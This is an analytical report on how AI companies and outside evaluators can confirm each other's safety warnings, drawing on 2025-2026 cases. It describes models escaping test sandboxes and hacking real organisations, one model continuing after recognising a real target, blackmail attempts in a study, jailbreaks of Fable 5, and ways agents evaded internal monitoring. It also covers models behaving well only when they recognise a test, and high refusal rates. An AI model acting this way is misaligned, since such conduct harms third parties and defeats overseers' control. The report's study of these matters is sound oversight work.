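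The exercise shows how much a comparison between models depends on what a company chooses to measure. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The first company could truthfully advertise fewer errors (15 against 50), and the second more correct answers (50 against 15). Readers also need the number of refusals to see that both models are right half the time when they answer.

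Grading caused another problem. In one test, OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 disguises each and had software score the answers. The Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and the software marked this as a failure. If OpenAI had published only the scores, it would have unintentionally made its competitor look worse than it was.

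#### Unfamiliar models

A company's tests also tend to suit the models it knows. OpenAI's testers found many of the prompts by probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses, then replayed them to Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI knew to look for.

The same problem affects OpenAI's tests for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. It had developed nearly all of the scenarios with Apollo Research to catch its own smaller reasoning models, so its models might have been expected to do worse. The tests may work equally well on both companies' models, or Claude might have done worse on tests designed to catch Claude.

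Even an attempt to treat the models equally can distort the results. OpenAI's models accept developer instructions through a separate channel that Claude lacked, so OpenAI did not use that channel in the comparison. In a test where the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, GPT-4.1 did poorly without the channel but scored above 0.75 out of 1 with it.

OpenAI cautioned against drawing sweeping conclusions from its results. Anthropic's team called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The results are good evidence that particular failures occur, since each company could look for them in its own model, but weak evidence about which company's models are safer.

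Companies can also stop competitors from testing their models. According to Briefly, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, one company's disclosure led another to find similar incidents in its own records within three days. The main events were these:

- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and had entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before.
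- **July 23 and 24:** Anthropic began to search the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, halted those tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. It published them on July 30 in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).
- **August 4:** OpenAI reported another incident, according to ComplexDiscovery. It had occurred in a test environment run by Irregular, the outside testing company involved in Anthropic's three incidents.
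- **August 5:** Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test run by Irregular, as CTV News reported.
- **September 18:** Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that the Wall Street Journal reported this first.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, as Anthropic itself says. It probably had an indirect effect on Meta and Google too. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular writes that it disabled the faulty test and reviewed its logs after working with a customer it doesn't name. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant labs in late July. If Anthropic was that customer, as the dates suggest, Google learned of break-ins that happened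 in May because OpenAI had admitted to a different one in July.

Google thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and it confirmed them about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. A recipient may therefore act on a warning and find that it was right without saying so publicly, so that outsiders underestimate how useful the warning was.

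Anthropic could check so quickly because it had kept the transcripts. It only needed to know what to look for, and could check without OpenAI's models or knowing how they had broken in. Apparently nobody had been looking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who was "taken aback" by how long the AI companies took to detect such behaviour.

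#### What did the later disclosures confirm?

Anthropic found a problem related to OpenAI's incident but less alarming in one respect. OpenAI's models had discovered an unknown software flaw and used it to get out of a closed environment, whereas Claude had an open internet connection because of a setup mistake, although its instructions said it had none. Anthropic therefore confirmed that a model under test could attack real systems without its developer noticing, but not that Claude could break out of a properly sealed environment.

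The disclosures involving Irregular are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all trace back to the same fault, according to Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, but one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. The Hugging Face incident was separate, as was one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions, so a faulty connection can't explain that case.

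A faulty connection also doesn't explain what the models did once they had signs that their targets were real. In all four runs of one scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised this, and Google's model reportedly did too. Anthropic nevertheless considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

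A rival can test that reading by putting its own model in a sealed network, giving it increasingly clear signs that the target belongs to a real company, and counting how often the model stops. This would be better than repeating the original runs, which would risk another break-in. Irregular has in any case cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

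### When the recipient finds nothing

Suppose Osier runs Larkfield's test and no records disappear. Osier's model may not have the flaw, the test may not work on that model, or Osier's engineers may not have tried hard enough.

Anthropic ran into the second possibility in its blackmail study. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison and wrote an adapted version, in which o3 tried blackmail in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. If the researchers had counted the confused runs, they might have mistaken the models' confusion for good behaviour.

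Larkfield's warning is particularly hard to check because it concerns a model that behaves well when it recognises a test. If Osier's engineers test their own model, it might pass for the same reason. They would have to make the test realistic enough that the model didn't recognise it, and they might not know whether they had succeeded.

The recipient's effort matters most when a failure is rare. Anthropic found intrusions in six of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 randomly chosen runs from that set would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any. Irregular adds that the incidents usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, so a tester who stopped early would have missed them. Anthropic later scanned far more material, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes, and its count of incidents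 rose from three to four.

The lead's estimate should reflect these doubts. If the test catches 80 percent of serious flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of one from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But if there is an even chance that the test doesn't work on Osier's model at all, its expected catch rate is only 40 percent, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 6 percent.

Osier can check whether Larkfield's test works by planting the flaw in a spare copy of the model. Its engineers could train the copy to delete records in realistic settings, then run the test on it. If the test misses the planted flaw, a clean result on the real model means very little. If the test catches it, the lead can be more confident in a clean result, though a flaw that arose by accident might be harder to detect than a planted one.

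Osier should also publish its clean result in as much detail as it would want from Larkfield. "We could not reproduce this" is as vague as "sometimes deleted records", and Osier's launch in nine days gives it a reason to stop looking early. If Osier reports that it saw no deletions in 3,000 realistic runs and that the test caught the planted flaw, Larkfield can say whether it used a different setting, and the two companies could then resolve their disagreement.

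### Findings too dangerous to publish in full

Publishing everything a rival needs to check a finding would, in some cases, help attackers. A company may also have to protect people who had no part in the test. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts because they could expose the organisations that Claude had broken into, but promised to release one transcript with light redactions.

To outsiders, a warning that withholds details out of caution looks much like an exaggerated one, because a company that had found a frightening weakness and a company that had found almost nothing could both write that they had seen something serious and could not responsibly say more. In 2026, CPO Magazine reported some suspicion that companies were "jumping on the 'AI hacking' press release bandwagon", and wrote that Meta had encouraged this suspicion by giving almost no details about the company its model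 hacked. Irregular confirmed that the Meta incident was real.

A company can often tell rivals how to look for a problem without telling them how to cause it. OpenAI's disclosure didn't include enough detail for a reader to repeat the attack on Hugging Face, but it included enough for Anthropic to search its own records. Similarly, Larkfield could describe the kind of deletion it saw and the signs of it in a log without revealing the details of its training method.

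The reasons for secrecy also tend to expire. OpenAI's models used a software flaw, which OpenAI reported to the company responsible, and such a flaw needs less secrecy once it is repaired. A recipient can ask the company issuing a warning when it could publish the details it has withheld. A cautious company should usually be able to name a condition, such as a repair or the consent of the affected organisation. An exaggerating company could invent one, but it would have to explain any continued secrecy once that condition was met.

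#### Sealed descriptions

Larkfield could write a full account now and prove later that the account hadn't changed. It would run the file through a hash function, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish only the string. Changing one word of the file would produce a different string. If Larkfield first added some random characters to the file to prevent guessing, nobody could work out the contents from the string. When Larkfield released the file, anyone could run the same procedure and compare the results.

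This would prove that Larkfield had written the account by a certain date, but the account could still be false. Larkfield could also seal ten different predictions and later open only the one that came true. To rule this out, it would have to say how many files it had sealed and commit to opening them all on a fixed date. A company with nothing to report would be reluctant to promise that.

#### Demonstrations

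Larkfield could instead show the finding to a few people who agreed to keep the details secret. The demonstration would be more convincing if these visitors chose the material. Suppose Larkfield says its model can find hidden flaws in software but won't explain how. The visitors could confirm the ability without learning how to copy it by bringing a program they had written that morning, with a flaw they had planted, and seeing whether the model found it.

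A demonstration works less well for misbehaviour. Larkfield could show its visitors a genuine deletion, but they would not know whether it happened once in five runs or once in 5,000. They would need to pick runs at random from the full log, which Larkfield might refuse to open to a competitor because it would reveal how the company trains and tests its models. Osier's engineers would also have a conflict of interest, since their employer wants to launch. The other companies, which did not see the demonstration, would have to decide whether to believe them.

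## Who can confirm a warning, and how independent are they?

Government agencies, specialist non-profits and individual experts can confirm an AI company's warning, but most depend on someone with a stake in the answer, such as an AI company that controls their access or a government that controls their budget. Their confirmation can still be valuable if they checked what the recipient needs to know. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model after a government agency confirmed a competitor's warning about it, and people still disagree about whether the agency checked the right thing.

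### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak within days and promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call the order the US government's first explicit limit on the release of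 a frontier model.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was also its cloud host. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) adds that Amazon makes its own Nova models, which compete with Claude for business customers. Amazon could gain from warning about a competitor's model, but it could lose far more as an investor because Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public.

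Jassy's warning looks like a costly signal, but whether it was one depends on the cost he expected. If he thought officials would ask Anthropic for a quiet repair, he would have expected the warning to cost Amazon almost nothing. Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he foresaw the export controls, though he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting on.

#### The calls

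There are at least four accounts of how Jassy came to raise the matter:

- Herrera and Nolan's sources say he mentioned the jailbreak on June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, including those of other companies.
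- Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback.
- The Financial Times, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy spoke to officials on June 12, and about frontier models in general more than Anthropic.
- Hugo Lowell of Wired, also quoted by Mowshowitz, heard that Jassy had first tried to phone Amodei, who didn't pick up.

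If the administration asked for feedback, Amazon looks less like a competitor making an accusation, but we may learn less from its answer. Mowshowitz presumes that officials asked whether anyone could use Fable to get information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon could truthfully have said yes, and could probably have said the same about any capable model.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios doesn't name them. Their calls would confirm Amazon's finding if each company had tested Fable itself, but not if they were only repeating what they had heard about Amazon's report.

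The two sides also describe Friday differently. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it didn't explain. The same source said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

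David Sacks, by then an adviser to the president, alleged that Amodei had called the jailbreak unimportant and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

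These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's own source says its executives told officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. An official who wanted the model taken down that afternoon could easily have heard this as a refusal.

### Was the flaw minor?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

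Anthropic later published a fuller comparison in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which weaker models, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic badly wanted its model back, so its word alone shouldn't settle the matter. Anyone with Amazon's report could easily check the claim, but very few people had it.

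Katie Moussouris of Luta Security was apparently the only outside expert to read the report. She writes in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that some of the flaws in the test were publicly known and that Amazon's researchers had planted the others. Fable refused the researchers' first request and, in her view, then did the ordinary work of repairing software and checking the repair. She concludes that the report should never have led to export controls.

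Moussouris is well qualified. She spent years helping to renegotiate international export controls on hacking tools, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She also said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and a company in trouble tends to pick a reviewer it expects to agree. Her earlier work had also left her with a low opinion of broad export controls.

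Her account of the test is probably still right, because Amazon and the government both had the report and could have contradicted her. Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen nobody claim she was mistaken. Amazon says it doesn't discuss its advice to governments, so its silence is weaker evidence that she is right.

Moussouris was less accurate about the remedy. She wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It admits that the classifier also stops more harmless programming requests, so Moussouris was right that a fix would make the model somewhat worse for defenders.

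Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that models like Mythos are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could reproduce the reported results. The signatories were a useful source on that general point because they use such models every day. They couldn't confirm Amazon's findings because, by Moussouris's account, they had not read the report.

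### Did the government consult its own experts?

Before imposing the restrictions, the White House had the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, help review the problem, according to a Wired report, *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). The NSA said that Fable's safeguards could be stripped away.

The NSA doesn't sell AI models, but it wasn't neutral. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that it was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. By then, the government had approved a list of organisations that could have access to Mythos, and Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

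The government's specialist testers of AI models, who work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined the talks only after the order, Wired reported. Ten days earlier, an executive order had divided the testing of new models among several security agencies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

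Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and reports that he attributed the decision to an evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer didn't make clear whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out. Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require them to.

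So the government probably had expert confirmation that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, but this was little evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic had said at the launch that no model could resist every jailbreak, and many security experts agree. If someone can bypass the safeguards of both safe and dangerous models, evidence of a bypass has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Officials needed to know whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that GPT-5.5 would not.

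### What would confirmation before the order have changed?

Mowshowitz describes an experiment that could have answered that question. Testers would take real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Without being told where the flaw is, some would attack the software using Fable and the reported jailbreak, and others would use GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If the people using Fable did no better, the jailbreak had not released the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

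A reasonable objection to this, which Mowshowitz also discusses, is that a failed safeguard can be alarming even if the first person to get past it does nothing harmful, just as a zoo should worry about an open cage before the bear attacks someone. A negative result would weaken the objection but not remove it, because a more skilled attacker might get further with the same technique.

The government also couldn't be sure it had time for testing. It could have asked for a 72-hour suspension while CAISI ran the comparison. If Fable had shown no advantage, it would have returned on about June 15 instead of July 1. If it had shown one, the government would have had a much stronger case for the controls, and other companies would have had a reason to look for the same weakness in their own models. Mowshowitz thinks that the White House was wrong about the jailbreak but that Anthropic should have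 taken the model down anyway while it argued.

Better evidence might not have changed the decision, because the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for it. Semafor linked the order to worries about Chinese access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and complained of a "lack of seriousness". An experiment on Fable could not have shown officials whether to trust the company. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who supports some export controls on AI, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

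#### How the controls ended

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported the next day that other agencies had judged Fable safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's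 testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the most relevant expert opinion in the case, but it comes to us through the company that benefits from it. A published report by CAISI would be better evidence because it could describe what the researchers tried and where they failed.

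Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first measure. The scale would make it harder for a competitor to present a trivial jailbreak as serious. But the companies drafting it share an interest in low scores, so an outside body should probably check how they apply it.

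### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned in a joint statement that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods, and they had told the US government first.

Few outsiders could check such a statement, and both companies stood to gain from it because it advertised the power of models they had not yet released. But The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency said it saw no immediate threat, which matched the companies' assessment.

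The British agency doesn't sell AI models. It belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence service that might prefer to keep weaknesses in other people's encryption secret, so it has little reason to confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. Its job was also easier than judging Fable's safeguards. A mathematician who has the method can work through it to see whether it succeeds, but failed attacks can't prove that a safeguard will hold, however many there are.

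The confirmation establishes only that the weakness exists and that specialists didn't know of it before. It doesn't establish how much computing power an attack would need, which websites or banks are exposed, or how much of the work the models did without human help. The agency may also have relied partly on American experts, since its information came through the US government. If it did, the two governments' opinions are not fully independent.

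It also doesn't settle what anyone should do. Anthropic and OpenAI both decided to move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, in the first half of 2027. A competitor could sensibly do the same based on the British statement, but it would need other evidence to decide whether models with such abilities are safe to release.

### Four tests of independence

A recipient can judge the independence of any outside body that confirms a warning by asking who pays it, who grants it access, who chooses its questions, and who can stop it from publishing. The evaluators that matter most to AI companies are CAISI, the UK AISI and METR, a California non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how they might escape control.

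| Test | CAISI | UK AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The US government | The British government | Mainly donors |
| Who grants access? | AI companies, by agreement | AI companies, by agreement, and in June 2026 the US government | AI companies, by agreement |
| Who chooses the questions? | Its staff and the administration | Its staff, within government priorities | METR, within what a company will show it |
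| Who can block publication? | The Commerce Department | Ministers, at least in principle | Sometimes the company |

None of the three passes every test. A body that took no money, needed no permission and answered to nobody would have no way to see an unreleased model.

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. The credits are a smaller worry than a fee would be, but an evaluator that needs them has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power creates a mild version of the same problem for the US government's testers.

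In the Fable affair, both the company and the US government controlled access to Fable. US export controls shut out the UK AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Mowshowitz, Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused. The institute therefore lost access when an informed opinion from outside the dispute would have been most useful.

An honest evaluator can still mislead people if someone else chose a convenient question. The NSA's answer about Fable is one example. Another would be a company that asked testers to check whether a model helps with biological weapons when its real weakness was deleting records.

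METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not true of its other published reports. The disclosure helps because readers of that report know to ask what might be missing. An evaluator that never published anything unwelcome would deserve more suspicion than one that disclosed an approval requirement.

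By that standard the UK AISI has done fairly well. In February 2026 it developed a stronger way to attack the safeguards of closed models (CNAS, 2026), and in August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's own tests. Both results were awkward for the companies that give it access, and the second was also awkward for the institute.

#### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

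METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring is a good test of whether an evaluator can criticise a company that lets it in. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents inside the company. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that the researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all.

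OpenAI now says that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Competitors could believe METR's findings more readily than the same criticism from Anthropic, and could look for the same gaps in their own systems. But METR's review described OpenAI's monitoring as of July 21 and wasn't published until October 22, so any competitors with the same gaps went three months without the warning.

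METR also began a placement inside Anthropic in October 2026. An evaluator working there can notice things the company would never think to test for, and can ask why it made a particular safety decision. But the evaluator could become less independent, because they may come to like the people there and Anthropic can end the placement. Competitors will learn more from the placement if METR can say publicly what it asked to see and whether Anthropic refused.

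#### Heidy Khlaaf's doubts

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the problem is more fundamental than money or access. Khlaaf's background is in checking safety-critical systems such as nuclear plants, where society had largely settled how much risk was acceptable before inspections began. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, which should be made democratically, and replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones of their own.

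If they are right, an evaluator can refuse every payment and still not be independent, because it sees the danger the same way as the companies it examines. Both may look closely for signs that a model could escape control but barely consider whether a hospital should use it.

Defenders of the evaluators can point to METR's findings at OpenAI, which were specific, unflattering and followed by a change. They can also say that the older methods need things AI doesn't yet have, such as a precise specification of what the system should do and a long record of its failures. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have worked at AI companies or alongside people who do, so excluding them would leave few evaluators.

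These replies answer the charge that evaluators go easy on companies better than they answer Khlaaf's charge. METR showed that it would criticise OpenAI's monitoring, but the two already agreed that monitoring was important. For a recipient, such shared views matter most when a warning covers the whole industry, because the choice of which dangers to study is in dispute. They matter much less when the claim is narrow, such as whether Larkfield's model deletes records.

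### When the evaluator has a stake

A government can also be a competitor. The Trump administration has told CAISI to assess both American and foreign AI systems and to represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad. In a September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that the report showed that American AI was dominant and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

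CAISI's evaluation resembles a drug trial that one manufacturer runs on another's product, and the same precautions apply. CAISI chose the tests. For example, it counted how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but not the American government's, so a Chinese reader could fairly call that test one-sided.

CAISI's stake in the result doesn't make its jailbreak figures for DeepSeek wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a laboratory in Paris or Beijing could run the same requests and publish any different result. Few people outside Anthropic could repeat all of CAISI's work on Fable, so its reported praise for Fable's safeguards is in this respect harder to trust than its findings about DeepSeek, even though it had more reason to be biased about DeepSeek.

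Osier's safety lead might treat findings from an evaluator with a stake in the result in much the same way. If Larkfield's home government confirmed that Larkfield's model was safe, the lead would want to see the tests, but could more readily believe a finding that the model deleted records, because it would hurt a company the government was proud of. Ideally, an institute in a third country would run the same test on both companies' models. Osier and Larkfield would each propose half the scenarios, and neither could block publication of the results.

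## Have earlier warnings from AI companies proved accurate?

AI companies' best-known warnings have been more accurate about what models can do than about how much harm would follow. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, but nine months later the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic said in 2026 that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and independent tests supported that claim. Two other prominent warnings are harder to judge.

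| Warning | What the company claimed, and by when | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | People could use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam (no date) | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Not borne out for GPT-2 itself |
| Biological weapons, July 2023 | A "substantial risk" that AI without safeguards could supply every missing step in two to three years | No significant gain for novices using mid-2025 models in a laboratory | Not borne out by 2025, undecided since |
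| AI-run espionage, November 2025 | Hackers had already used Claude for most of a campaign | Outsiders couldn't check the campaign, but similar attacks spread in 2026 | Trend borne out, details unconfirmed |
| Mythos, April 2026 | The model was too good at hacking for general release | British tests confirmed the ability, and a rival's model was soon comparable | Ability borne out, danger of release undecided |

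### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, a text generator and forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

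Many researchers thought the fuss over GPT-2 was unjustified. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics, some of whom said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital rights group EFF warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

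OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, to allow time to study the risks of each (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). When it published the full model in November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72.

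The finding is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI announced it on the day it released the full model, when the public had used only smaller versions. But evidence of misuse would have made OpenAI's warning look justified, so the company had little reason to overlook any.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic. A rival assessing past warnings would have to decide whether to count the announcement's warning toward OpenAI's record, Anthropic's, or both.

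### Biological weapons

In July 2023, Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026), AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added safeguards.

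A large trial began just before that period. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

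The people with AI tended to get further before they failed. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Too few people finished to rule out a useful gain.

The models in the trial had no safety classifiers switched on, so the trial was a reasonable test of a forecast about AI without safeguards. The result is only moderate evidence against Amodei's forecast, because he had predicted that AI would supply missing knowledge, and the trial also tested whether beginners could keep cells alive.

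Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 ended up with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger gain.

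AI already helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed experts on some computer-based tasks. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

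The most recent evidence is more reassuring but limited. The AI developer Reflection concluded in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither its own Beam model nor the Chinese model Kimi K3 materially helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection also had a reason to favor this finding because it wanted to release Beam. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

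Even perfect evidence might not settle whether Amodei was right. If "substantial risk" meant a 20 percent chance, the event would fail to happen four times out of five even if the forecast was sound.

### The espionage campaign

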